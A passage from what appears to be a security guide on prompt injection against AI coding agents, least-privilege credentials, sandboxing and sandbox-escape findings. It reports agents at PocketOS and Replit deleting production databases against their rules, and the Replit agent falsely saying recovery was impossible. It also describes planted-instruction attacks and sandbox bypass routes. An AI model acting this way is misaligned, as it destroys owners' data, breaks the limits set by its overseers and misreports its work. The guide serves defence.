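A model that is ten times more resistant to planted instructions can face about ten times as many attempts at the same overall risk. An attacker who can automate the attempts may be able to cancel that improvement with little effort. Attempts can also be spread across many people. If 100 developers' agents each read the same poisoned page once, the attacker has made 100 attempts.

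Real attempts are rarely independent, and Adversa's result, with a few added assumptions, shows why. Suppose Auto picks one of three models at random for each session, and one of them follows the planted text half the time while the other two never do. The average success rate is then one in six, or about 17%.

If ten developers each open the page in a separate session, the formula applies, and the chance of at least one theft is about 84%. If one developer opens it ten times in a single session, the model stays the same throughout. Two times out of three, that model always refuses, so repeated attempts fail. Otherwise, the attack is almost certain to work at least once. The overall chance is therefore about 33%, not the 84% calculated from the average rate.

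Assuming that attempts are independent can also understate the risk. An attacker who sees which attempts fail can improve the next one, so the success rate rises with repeated attempts. But David C recommends investigating failed tool requests because attackers will probably need to refine their attacks, and an operator who notices the early failures can stop further attempts.

A single percentage from an injection test means little unless the reader knows how many times the attacker could try, whether the attacker could adapt, and what counted as success. An agent that repeats a planted sentence in its reply does much less harm than one that sends out a password file, but a test could count both as successful injections.

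Refusals are also weak evidence unless there are many trials. If a model refuses 20 attempts out of 20, the true success rate of the attacks could still be as high as 14%, because a model with that rate would refuse 20 in a row about one time in 20. Lowering that upper limit to 1% would take roughly 300 refusals in a row, and the result would still apply only to attacks like the ones in the test.

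### Restricting what a misled agent can do

Even though some attempts will succeed, the operator can limit what the attacker gains from each one. David C therefore gives priority to deterministic safeguards, ordinary software that applies the same limits to the agent's actions however persuasive the planted text is. Agent security depends on the whole system around the model, and the model's training is only one part of it.

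Meta's Agents Rule of Two, published in 2025, turns this into a test that an operator can apply before starting an agent. It names three abilities:

- reading input that an attacker could have written
- reaching sensitive systems or private data
- changing things or communicating with the outside world

An unsupervised agent should have no more than two of them in one session. If the task needs all three, the agent has to be supervised by a person or through some other reliable check.

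Copilot's agent had all three in Adversa's test: it read a stranger's page, could open the file of production secrets, and could send data to an outside server. Removing any one of them would have prevented that theft. The table applies the same choice to the online shop's agent.

| Ability removed | What the agent can still do | What the shop gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Reading untrusted input | Fix the shop's own code and release it | Web documentation, customers' bug reports and unfamiliar packages |
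| Reaching sensitive systems or data | Read the web, change code and run tests on dummy data | Diagnosing faults that appear only with live data |
| Changing things or communicating outside | Read customers' reports next to live records and suggest a cause | Automatic repair; a developer makes the change |

The second row fits most programming work. The shop's failing test, for example, needed only one project folder and a test database. The first row is harder to achieve than it looks, because a company's own repository usually contains outside code, and even an error message can include text that a customer typed. The third row means blocking almost all network access, because a request for a web page can carry data out.

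The Rule of Two is a rough guide, and an agent that follows it can still do harm. An agent that reads the web and writes code has only two of the abilities, but a planted instruction could lead it to add a security flaw to the shop's checkout code. If nobody catches the change, the ordinary release process will put it into production. Limits that apply to one session can also fail when an attack spans several. An agent might read a malicious page and save a note in the project's instruction file, where an agent with access to production will later read it.

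David C mentions a stricter principle, that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. The principle came out of an exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista. An agent reading a stranger's comment on a public project could then do only what the stranger could do, such as read public code or post a reply. This rule is easy to reason about but very restrictive. For example, the agent could not commit a fix for a bug that a customer reported, because the customer could not commit one.

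Another approach is to decide what the agent will do before it reads anything untrusted. David C cites a paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich as one of the first major publications on preventing injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, splits the work between two models and an ordinary program. Suppose the shop's developer asks the agent to summarize a support ticket and send the summary to the engineer on duty.

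1. The first model sees the developer's request but not the ticket. It writes a short plan in code: fetch the ticket, summarise it, look up the engineer's address and send the summary there.
2. The second model reads the ticket and writes the summary. It has no tools, so it cannot send or change anything.
3. The program carries out the plan. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from, and before each action it checks that record against rules that the operator has set.

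If the ticket contains an instruction to send the password file to another address, the second model may well follow it. But the plan has no step that opens the password file, and the address comes from the company directory. At most, the ticket can make the summary wrong. That can still matter, for instance if the engineer acts on a false report that a server has failed, but the attacker no longer controls the agent's tools.

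CaMeL works best when someone can write the plan in advance, but a lot of programming can't be planned that way. An agent fixing a test usually cannot know which file to open until it has read the error message. If that message is untrusted, CaMeL's first model cannot use it freely to choose the next step without giving up the separation that makes the design safe. Someone also has to write rules that are strict enough to stop data from going where it shouldn't, but loose enough to allow legitimate work. A second paper that David C cites, by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, describes different designs for different situations. That is probably the right approach, because a support summary and an open-ended debugging session do not need the same design.

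Even a firm limit can have a gap that the vendor left for convenience. GitHub lets users restrict its hosted coding agent's network access with a firewall. In describing its security principles, GitHub explains that MCP connections bypass this firewall automatically, to balance security and usability. An operator who relies on the firewall has to check separately what each MCP server can send out.

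### When better models and filters are enough

These drawbacks are the main argument for relying on better-trained models and filters instead. A developer whose agent cannot read documentation or see a real error message may go back to doing the work by hand, or find a way around the limits. Better training requires no extra work from the developer, and two of the models in Adversa's test refused an attack that succeeded against another model half the time. Filters can stop careless attacks and slow skilled ones. For an agent that works on a disposable copy of the code with dummy data, training and filters may well be all the protection needed.

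A low success rate for planted instructions is less reassuring once the agent has access to production. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. If the agent can reach only a test database, the operator should expect to rebuild it at some point, which might take an hour. If the agent can read the live customer database, the operator faces the same chance of a data breach. Better training would reduce both risks by the same proportion, but only the risk to the test database was tolerable to begin with.

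An agent's resistance to planted instructions can also change after testing, because the vendor may release a new model or an automatic setting may choose a different one. A model that writes better code is not necessarily harder to mislead. Operators that depend on a model's refusals therefore have good reason to lock the agent to a specific model and repeat their tests before changing it.

A model's resistance to planted instructions is also harder to verify than a software patch. An operator can confirm that a laptop has the Plugin4Shell fix by reading the agent's version number. A model's version number shows only which test results apply to it, and attackers may have found more effective wording since those tests.

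## Limiting credentials and permissions

Operators can't be sure how a model will respond to planted instructions, but they can limit what its keys allow. The service that issued a key enforces the key's limits whether a harmful request comes from an attacker, a flaw in the harness or the model's own mistake. Narrow keys therefore help with risks that remain after patching.

Least privilege means giving an account only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. The idea dates from 1975, but companies have mostly based permissions on a person's role instead. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), this was because nobody could reconfigure a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read the task and choose the agent's permissions when assigning it.

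### What an operator can narrow

Many agents run under a developer's own login. Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules this out in *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, an interview by Zorz (2026). One reason is that nobody can then tell from the logs whether the agent or the developer took an action.

Thakker would give every agent its own identity. An agent that sorts support tickets works for the whole business, so it runs under its own identity, with permissions for that job only. An agent that changes infrastructure usually works for one engineer, so each of its requests also carries the engineer's identity. It can then do only what both the agent and the engineer are allowed to do, and the logs show both names. Thakker also separates permission to propose a change from permission to apply it.

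Read-only access is a sensible default for the new identity, but the permissions have to change with the task. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reaches GitHub through an MCP server. With an older type of token that covers all the user's repositories, the agent can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. A newer, fine-grained token can restrict it to reading that repository, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

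Tying permissions to a task involves more than choosing tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists allowing a tool only when the current step needs it, and limiting which file or recipient the tool may act on, how much data it returns, and what a sub-agent receives. For example, the online shop could let its agent query orders only in the test database, with card numbers removed from the results.

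Credentials should also expire. GitHub can issue an app a token that lasts one hour and covers only named repositories and permissions. In the earlier example of the shop's build server, an attacker had a working cloud key for 24 days. With one-hour keys, the attacker would have had to keep stealing new ones, and could not have done so after the team fixed the flaw. Thakker warns operators to check what is stored next to a short-lived token. A refresh token can obtain new tokens, so an agent that has one effectively has a long-lived secret.

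A credential proxy keeps the secret away from the agent, so a planted instruction cannot make the agent reveal it. The agent sends its request to the proxy without a key. The proxy checks which agent sent the request, obtains a short-lived credential for that request, attaches it and passes the request on.

An agent can still misuse access it gets through a credential proxy. Thakker describes a proxy that attaches credentials to any request as a confused deputy, a program that can be tricked into misusing its authority. If all agents share one credential behind the proxy, nobody can tell from the logs which agent made a request. Keeping the vault on the agent's own machine only moves the secret to another place on that machine.

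The remaining control is to check permissions at every call. A check at start-up can determine which tools the agent gets, but the model chooses the file, command or database record later, possibly after reading something an attacker wrote. Checking each call lets the harness or proxy evaluate the specific request, and lets the operator withdraw a permission during a session.

### PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its systems. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's flagship model at the time. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes what happened next:

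1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
2. It looked for a key that would let it do this and found a Railway token in a file unrelated to its task.
3. It sent Railway one deletion request, and Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation. The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds.

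Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything, and the project's rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user requested them. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That may be true, but ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* cautions that a model can write a convincing explanation unrelated to what caused its actions.

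PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. Crane says the company didn't know the token could also delete data and would never have stored it otherwise. Crane also writes that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything, and that Railway offers no tokens with narrower permissions.

Railway disputes the second part. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's own account of the incident, Abdelwahab lists account, workspace and project tokens, from broadest to narrowest. An operator can limit a project token to one environment, such as staging. The agent found an account token, which works across every workspace the account belongs to. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway's token-creation process did not make the right choice obvious.

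The key was therefore an account-wide token that PocketOS had made for domain work, although narrower types existed. Crane still has a point, because the three token types differ in where they work, and Abdelwahab mentions none limited to managing domains. A project token for the live service might also have been able to delete that service's database. Railway offers finer permissions through OAuth, which lets outside apps act for a user, but it designed that option for third-party apps.

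The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane reported that they had disappeared with the volume, and PocketOS restored from the most recent copy it could recover, which was three months old. When people arrived to collect cars on Saturday morning, the rental companies had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the data.

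Railway recovered all of the customer's data. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups offsite.

Railway then changed its API, the interface through which programs send it requests, so that deletions now wait 48 hours, as deletions in the dashboard already did. Railway also delays deleting the backups, and it promised to reconsider how it presents token permissions. Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as admitting some fault.

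Railway's MCP server uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools, but an agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project. Abdelwahab encourages customers to connect agents through this server and overstates its protection by claiming that these limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue" there.

Less detail is available about what PocketOS changed. Crane's post covers the recovery work and demands on vendors. ServiceNow reports that Crane later demonstrated a changed setup on video, but its article does not list the changes.

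A patch from Cursor might have made the agent more cautious, but the token would still have been in the file. The table shows how other controls would probably have affected the outcome.

| Control | Probable effect at PocketOS |
|---|---|
| Separate agent identity, limited to staging | Little, as long as the agent could still read the stray token |
| Token behind a proxy that allows only domain changes | The proxy would have refused the deletion |
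| Project token limited to staging | No access to production, but no use for managing live domains either |
| Token that expires after an hour | Probably useless by the time the agent found it |
| 48-hour delay on deletions | Volume deleted from view, but easy to restore |

### Working out what a task needs

Someone has to choose an agent's permissions before it starts work, but the agent often doesn't discover what access it needs until it is doing the task. Models do not reliably predict these needs either. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthBench, in which frontier models withheld access that a task required and granted access that was unnecessary.

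The permissions an agent needs also differ from task to task. *SkillScope* (2026), a study of agent skills, points out that the same action by the same skill can be legitimate for one request and excessive for another. For example, uploading a report is legitimate if the user asked to publish it, but excessive if the user only asked for a spelling check.

Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions for a task. One option might let the agent read all of a user's files, while another lets it read a few files and the user's calendar. Each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examined the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish and found such cases in about 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft 365 data, and in 3.2% of Google tasks.

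Ranking permissions by level is not enough to choose between them, because two permissions at the same level can give very different amounts of access. Microsoft's own scale assigns the same level to one grant that reaches 11 endpoints (addresses where a program can request a particular operation) and another that reaches 355. Someone who picks a permission by its label could grant far more access than intended, much as PocketOS did with its domain token.

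One way round these difficulties is to take a permission away and see whether the task still works. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, apply this to the instruction files that agents read in code repositories. Suppose a developer asks for a function to have a new name, and the repository's instructions tell the agent to upload an archive to an outside server first. Aletheia works as follows:

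1. A model translates the instructions into separate permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the server.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three.
3. The agent repeats the task from the same starting point, once for each permission, with that permission blocked. It still sees the original instructions.
4. If the code passes the same tests with and without a permission, Aletheia marks that permission as unnecessary and flags the instruction file.

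A file that requests *n* permissions takes *n* + 1 runs. Aletheia also checks that each restriction reduces access, since blocking one file achieves nothing if the agent can still read the whole folder.

Shi and colleagues tested 314 malicious instruction files and 85 harmless ones. Aletheia flagged all the malicious files and wrongly flagged three of the harmless ones (3.5%). With only 85 harmless files, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 10%. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average.

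The evaluation tested every file with the same small renaming task and one model, GPT-5.5. This is close to the easiest possible case, because renaming a function requires little more than editing code. Many real tasks require downloading packages or contacting a server, and the instructions in a malicious file could require access that looks much the same. Aletheia would also miss an instruction to add a security flaw to the code the agent is already editing, because that requires no additional permission.

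An operator using this method to trim permissions should also test the final set as a whole. If an agent has two editing tools, removing either one may do no harm, so both will look unnecessary, but the agent needs at least one of them to do the work. A permission that one task doesn't need may be essential to another, so a flag is a reason to look at the file, not proof of an attack.

### Separate permissions for sub-agents

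Even a well-chosen set of permissions can be too broad if several agents share it. Some harnesses divide a task among sub-agents, with one running the tests and another editing the code. If both have every permission the task needs, an instruction planted in the test output reaches a sub-agent that can change the source.

Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, built CapScope, a system that limits the permissions of each sub-agent. Before the agent reads any file contents, a model uses the developer's request and the names of the project's files to predict which files and commands the task will need. Ordinary software turns this prediction into a fixed upper limit on permissions. Each sub-agent gets a share of those permissions, and the harness checks every tool call against the calling sub-agent's share. The sub-agent running the tests may still follow a planted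 instruction to edit the source code, but the harness will refuse the edit.

The test used five small Python projects, each with one bug. Bouras and colleagues planted instructions in five places: the project's README, its agent instruction file, a skill, a source comment and the test output. They compared CapScope with three other arrangements, running each combination three times, for 300 runs. All runs used the model qwen3.5-flash.

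| Permissions | Planted action carried out | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No permission checks | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for all tasks | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
| One policy per task, shared by all sub-agents | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy blocked familiar dangers, such as access to password files, but made almost no difference because the planted actions looked like ordinary project work. Fitting the policy to the task helped somewhat, and CapScope, which also divided the permissions among the sub-agents, helped most.

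All three successful attacks on CapScope were among the 15 runs that targeted the agent instruction file. An attacker who can choose where to plant the text would choose that file, and could try repeatedly. Fifteen runs are too few to give a precise rate, but the overall attack success rate of 4% probably understates the risk from such an attacker.

CapScope also doesn't keep secrets confidential. Its limits on reading apply to the agent's file-reading tool, but a permitted search command can still look elsewhere on the machine. Permitted test commands run whatever code the project contains. An operator would therefore still need a sandbox.

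### Permissions that grow and shrink

Fixed permissions tend to be too narrow for some tasks and too broad for others. Parkinson and colleagues propose elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small set of permissions and temporarily gets more when it needs them. The owner limits which extra permissions the agent can get, and some combinations are always forbidden. Each extra permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

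The cost per minute is *s* × (*h*₁*w*₁ + *h*₂*w*₂ + …), with one term for each borrowed permission. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests. The multiplier *s* is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination of permissions that the session has already acquired.

The system forbids an agent from combining all three abilities in Meta's Rule of Two. An agent that has read untrusted text has one of them, so *s* is 1.5. With two abilities, *s* is 3, and the system refuses the third at any price. Abilities still count after a loan expires, because the agent may remember what it read.

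In the paper's example, an agent fixes a failing build in a public repository. It has already read public issues, so borrowing read access to the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Adding write access gives it a second ability and raises the cost to 3 × (1 + 3), or 12 units a minute. An agent that reads for six minutes and then holds write access for six more pays 93 units in total, which includes a small increase because its second request raises *h* slightly. Borrowing both permissions for 20 minutes at the start would have cost 240 units.

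In another example, a planted instruction leads the agent to collect private code and publish it. The agent gets temporary access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. The rule against combining certain permissions prevents the agent from publishing the code. The budget only limits how much private code the agent can hold, and for how long.

These figures come from a short simulation with illustrative settings, and nobody has yet shown that the whole system works in practice. The system also depends on all the agent's access passing through the software that issues the loans. The agent at PocketOS would have bypassed that software, because it found the Railway token in a file. It needed only nine seconds of access to delete the database, so loans measured in minutes offer little protection against actions like that.

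*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested one part of the idea, that agents might choose less powerful tools if they could see how powerful each one was. The experiment ran eight models through 544 scenarios from an existing benchmark. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, all capable of completing the task. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, so the agent had to decide whether to try again or use something stronger. The agent at PocketOS also turned to a more powerful route after an error.

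Labelling each tool with its privilege reduced premature use of the powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points. Labels giving irrelevant information, such as response times, did not help. On most models, however, the privilege labels mainly delayed the switch to a powerful tool until the agent had tried all the ordinary ones. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better, in the best case raising the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool from 18.8% to 51.1%. Labels are easy to add, but an operator shouldn't rely on them where a powerful tool could do serious damage.

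Permissions also accumulate over time, because people add them when something fails and have little reason to remove them. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows in which 99.8% had more privilege than they needed, and a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions. Both predate the widespread use of coding agents, but agents often inherit accounts like these. Under the elastic proposal, the owner would regularly review the permissions an agent had stopped using and those it kept borrowing. A permission that an agent borrows frequently is useful, but may still be too dangerous for it to hold permanently.

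### The cost to productivity

Narrow permissions can slow agents down and stop legitimate work. CapScope took more than twice as long on average as runs without permission checks and completed four fewer repairs. In two of its seven failures, the initial prediction had left out write access that the repair needed. In two others, the sub-agent running the tests proposed the right edit, but the system never passed the proposal to the sub-agent that could make the edit. In the remaining three, the code passed its tests but the session ran out of time.

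Those times probably overstate the delay in everyday use. Every run contained a planted instruction, and the model often repeated a request after the harness refused it. The mean also includes five runs that reached the 15-minute limit, while the median was 208 seconds. But the test covered only small repairs, and Bouras and colleagues expect that large refactors and long-running jobs may more often lack permissions they need.

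People also have to write the rules and approve exceptions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* notes that the field has no agreed way to evaluate these systems, and recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delays and the burden on users as well as blocked attacks. *Permission Denied* (2026) proposes a benchmark that runs existing coding tasks under different limits on network access, files and system privileges, and compares the agent's success and cost with those of an unrestricted run.

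Operators can avoid much of this burden by first removing access that the agent never needs. Removing a production password file from a project folder doesn't slow down an agent that is fixing a test with dummy data. Stricter limits on each file or command are more burdensome, and are easier to justify when the agent can reach something whose loss would seriously harm the business.

### The access review after a disclosure

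When someone publishes a flaw in a coding agent, the operator should install any patch and also review what the agent could reach, because an attacker may have had the same access.

1. **Inventory the agents.** The list should include agents on laptops, in pipelines and on vendors' servers, with each one's version, owner, account, plugins and MCP servers.
2. **Find what each can reach.** The operator should search the agent's files for keys and check what each key really allows, because its name or original purpose may be misleading. It should also look for indirect routes, such as a pipeline job that the agent can start.
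3. **Remove what is unneeded.** Logs show which permissions the agent has used, but they can miss rare needs, such as an annual job. Disabling a permission for a while before deleting it makes a mistake easier to reverse. Representative tasks should then run again with the reduced set.
4. **Replace exposed keys.** As with the shop's build server, this covers every key the vulnerable agent could read, and the fix comes before the new keys.

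For the shop's laptop agent, the review might lead to these decisions:

| Access found | Decision |
|---|---|
| File of production passwords | Replace the passwords and keep the new ones out of the project folder |
| GitHub token for all repositories | Revoke it and issue one-hour tokens for the checkout repository |
| Developer's cloud session | Run the agent under its own account, with no cloud access |
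| Token for publishing packages | Revoke it and publish only through the pipeline |
| Live database, through MCP | Disconnect it and offer the test database instead |

The new keys should have narrower permissions than the old ones wherever possible. If PocketOS had replaced its domain token with another account-wide token in the same file, the next agent to find it could have deleted the database just as easily.

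## Separating agents from production

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can do with the keys an operator gives it. They would have helped less at PocketOS, where the agent found a key nobody had meant it to use. Isolation addresses that problem by running the agent where it cannot reach production keys, files or servers. An operator can isolate a single command, the whole agent or the production system itself, and each choice leaves something different exposed.

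### Limits on files, processes and network addresses

A command sandbox restricts the shell commands that an agent runs. The operating system enforces the limits, so they hold even when planted text has misled the model. According to Anthropic, the limits in Claude Code also cover every process that a command starts, so a script can't get around them by launching another script.

With the default limits described earlier, a misled agent cannot use a sandboxed command to change another project or the developer's start-up files. It can still read most files on the computer and damage the project it is working on.

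The network limits work through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on traffic only to approved domains. Anthropic argues that a sandbox needs both file limits and network limits. A command with open network access could send out any keys it can read, and a command that can write anywhere could change the system to give itself network access.

The proxy filters connections by domain name because it does not inspect encrypted traffic. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let stolen data leave the sandbox. It also warns against letting sandboxed commands connect to powerful background services on the same machine, because these services may do what the sandbox forbids.

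The largest gap is that this sandbox covers only shell commands. Claude Code's own file and web tools run outside it, as do local MCP servers and hooks (commands that the harness runs automatically at set points). If the online shop's developer turns the sandbox on, the agent's MCP connection to the live database still works as before. Blocking shell commands from reading the password file also doesn't stop the built-in file reader, which needs a separate permission rule.

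### Containers, virtual machines and hosted agents

A container is a packaged environment with its own files and network settings. It isolates the whole agent, including its file tools, hooks and local MCP servers, and the agent can see only the host folders that the operator connects. Containers share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a kernel flaw might let an attacker escape onto the host. A virtual machine has its own kernel, like a separate computer, which is why Anthropic calls it the strongest separation. An attacker inside a virtual machine would normally also need a flaw in the software that runs it to reach the host.

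Neither protects what the operator puts inside. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that if Codex runs in a container with its own sandbox turned off, a malicious project can send out anything available in the container, including Codex's own credentials. A firewall limits where data can be sent, as in Anthropic's example container, which blocks every address the operator has not approved.

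Hosted agents run in a container or virtual machine on the vendor's servers, separate from the developer's personal files and open logins. In OpenAI's Codex cloud, a setup phase can use the network and the operator's secrets to install what the project needs. The service then removes the secrets before the agent starts, and by default the agent works offline. An instruction planted in the code therefore can't make the agent steal those secrets, unless a setup script has copied them into a file.

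A company that uses a hosted agent has to trust isolation it cannot inspect, and the code the agent writes still enters the company's repository. Some organisations route Claude Code's cloud sessions to their own servers instead, but they then have to provide the isolation, network limits and protection for Git credentials themselves.

Separating production means giving it its own accounts, credentials and data, so that nothing in the development environment can change it. The table assumes that planted text has misled the agent on the shop's laptop and that the harness allows whatever the agent requests. It compares three arrangements, each used alone: Claude Code's command sandbox with its default limits, a container with the project folder and a firewall, and separate production accounts with no production keys on the laptop.

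| Harmful action | Command sandbox | Container | Separate production accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the production passwords in the project folder | Possible | Possible, because the folder is inside | No such file on the laptop |
| Read server login keys elsewhere on the laptop | Possible | Blocked | Possible, but the keys don't open production |
| Send a file to an unapproved server from the shell | Blocked | Blocked | Possible, but no production secrets to send |
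| Delete live data through MCP | Possible | Possible if the firewall allows the connection | Only test data within reach |
| Add a security flaw to the checkout code | Possible | Possible | Possible, and the next release may carry it into production |

Separate accounts protect production more than the other two controls, but they leave the laptop unprotected. None of the three controls stops the agent from writing bad code, because the agent has to be able to write code to do its job.

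### What is on at installation

Codex starts with its sandbox on, and Claude Code starts with its sandbox off. The table gives the documented defaults for both products.

| | Claude Code on a laptop | Codex on a laptop | Claude Code cloud session | Codex cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Off until someone enables it | On | Virtual machine | Container |
| Where commands can write | Project and temporary folders, once the sandbox is on | Project and temporary folders | Inside the virtual machine | Inside the container |
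| Network | Approval for each new domain, once the sandbox is on | Off | List of allowed domains | Off while the agent works |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Own sandbox | Runs on Anthropic's servers | Runs on OpenAI's servers |

Auto mode's second model gives new Claude Code users some protection, but Anthropic describes it as a control on individual actions, not an isolation boundary. Copilot's command-line agent similarly depends on approval prompts. Of the three, only Codex uses the operating system by default to restrict the agent's access to the rest of a laptop. OpenAI's *Permissions* confirms that this applies on native Windows, macOS and Linux.

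Codex turns network access off by default, so a developer has to approve commands that need it, such as one that downloads a missing package. Turning network access on avoids these approvals, but it lets the agent's commands reach any address unless someone also enables a separate feature that applies domain rules. That feature is also off by default.

For Claude Code, turning the sandbox on is only the start. If the sandbox cannot run, perhaps because a component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it. When the sandbox blocks a command, the agent may ask to run it again outside. In manual mode the user decides. In auto mode the second model does, and an existing rule that allows the command approves the retry without a prompt. An operator that wants a firm boundary therefore has to change three settings:

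- turn the sandbox on
- make Claude Code exit if the sandbox cannot start
- disable retries outside the sandbox

If the operator disables the retry through centrally managed settings, Claude Code also ignores project settings that would loosen the sandbox. Without central control, developers can change the limits themselves. The University of Vermont tells its staff that sandbox rules from different sources merge, so users can expand what commands can read, but nobody can override a managed rule that denies access.

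OpenAI offers similar controls and applies them to its own employees. It requires Codex to run in one of two sandboxed modes and has a company-wide network policy that allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval before Codex contacts unfamiliar ones.

Containers are harder to enforce because Claude Code will still run without one, even if an operator adds a container definition to every repository. Anthropic calls this arrangement a convention and suggests using device-management software to stop developers from running the agent outside the container.

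The sandbox is also worth testing. Anthropic supplies a few commands for this and advises asking the agent to run them. If the developer types them directly into Claude Code's shell prompt, they usually run outside the sandbox and therefore don't test it.

### Replit's shared database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs programs from plain-language requests. After about nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which SaaStr says held 1,206 executive records and more than 1,196 company profiles.

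Lemkin's agent had instructions in a project file to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first, according to Heise's *Artificial intelligence*. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on code and other actions, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After its queries returned no results, the agent ran a database command anyway. It later wrote that it had "panicked", but this explanation deserves as much caution as the PocketOS agent's.

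The instructions did not restrict what the agent could do because they were only text for the model to read, and nothing in Replit's software checked commands against the freeze. SaaStr writes that enforcing a freeze was "simply impossible" on the platform. The agent could also reach live data from an ordinary development session because Replit used one database for previews, testing and production, which Lemkin hadn't known.

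The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that recovery was impossible, but he restored the data (Fortune, 2025). Heise describes the application as a demonstration containing real data and says Lemkin lost around 100 hours of work. That figure may not measure what was lost, because SaaStr gives more than 100 hours as the time spent building before the deletion.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, which Tom's Hardware quotes him as saying would prevent such a deletion "categorically". The company also promised better recovery tools and a planning-only mode for the agent. SaaStr welcomed the separation but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze.

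According to Replit, the agent can currently edit the development database but cannot modify the production one, though for most applications it can read live data through a replica, a read-only copy that Replit keeps up to date. When the developer publishes a new version, Replit says it applies any structural changes from the development database to production. It first flags changes that could remove data, lets the developer test them on a copy and waits for approval.

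This would have stopped the deletion in Lemkin's case even if the model ignored its instructions. But an agent that can read customer records can still leak them if planted text misleads it and it has a way to send data out. A structural change can still delete a column of live data if the developer approves it without looking closely. The protection covers the production database that Replit manages, but some applications use a database that the developer connected separately.

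Old setups can also remain in use after the default changes. Under Replit's earlier system, copying an application also copied its database address, so the original and the copy could share one database. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost eleven months after Lemkin's database was deleted.

### The 48,000 files

The separation between test and live data can also fail inside an ordinary folder. In September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account is based on a Reddit post that the developer has since removed.

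An AI coding agent was rebuilding a testing environment as part of repairs to software that analyses historical stock-options data. The environment contained junctions, which are Windows links that make a folder stored elsewhere appear to be inside the current one. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, the agent treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them and deleted live files. It also deleted the project's Git history, and the developer had no remote backup.

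Claude Code's sandbox may not have been available, since it doesn't run on native Windows. On a system that supports it, the sandbox would have blocked the deletion if the live files were outside the project folder, but allowed it if the test and live files were both inside. A container holding a copy of the project would have protected the originals in either case.

### Flaws in the sandboxes themselves

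An operator that turns on all the available limits still depends on the vendor having built them correctly. On 20 July 2026, researchers at Pillar Security, which sells endpoint-protection software, began publishing seven findings about the sandboxes and related protections in four leading coding agents. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) summarises them. In almost every case, the weakness was in how the sandbox connected to trusted software on the rest of the machine, and the agent had not broken through the sandbox directly.

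| Product | Findings | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Three | Fixed all three, two of them in version 3.0.0 |
| Codex | One | OpenAI fixed it in version 0.95.0 and paid a bounty for a high-severity flaw |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | One, shared | Fixed, with a published advisory, according to Pillar |
| Antigravity | Two | Google accepted both as valid but lowered their severity |

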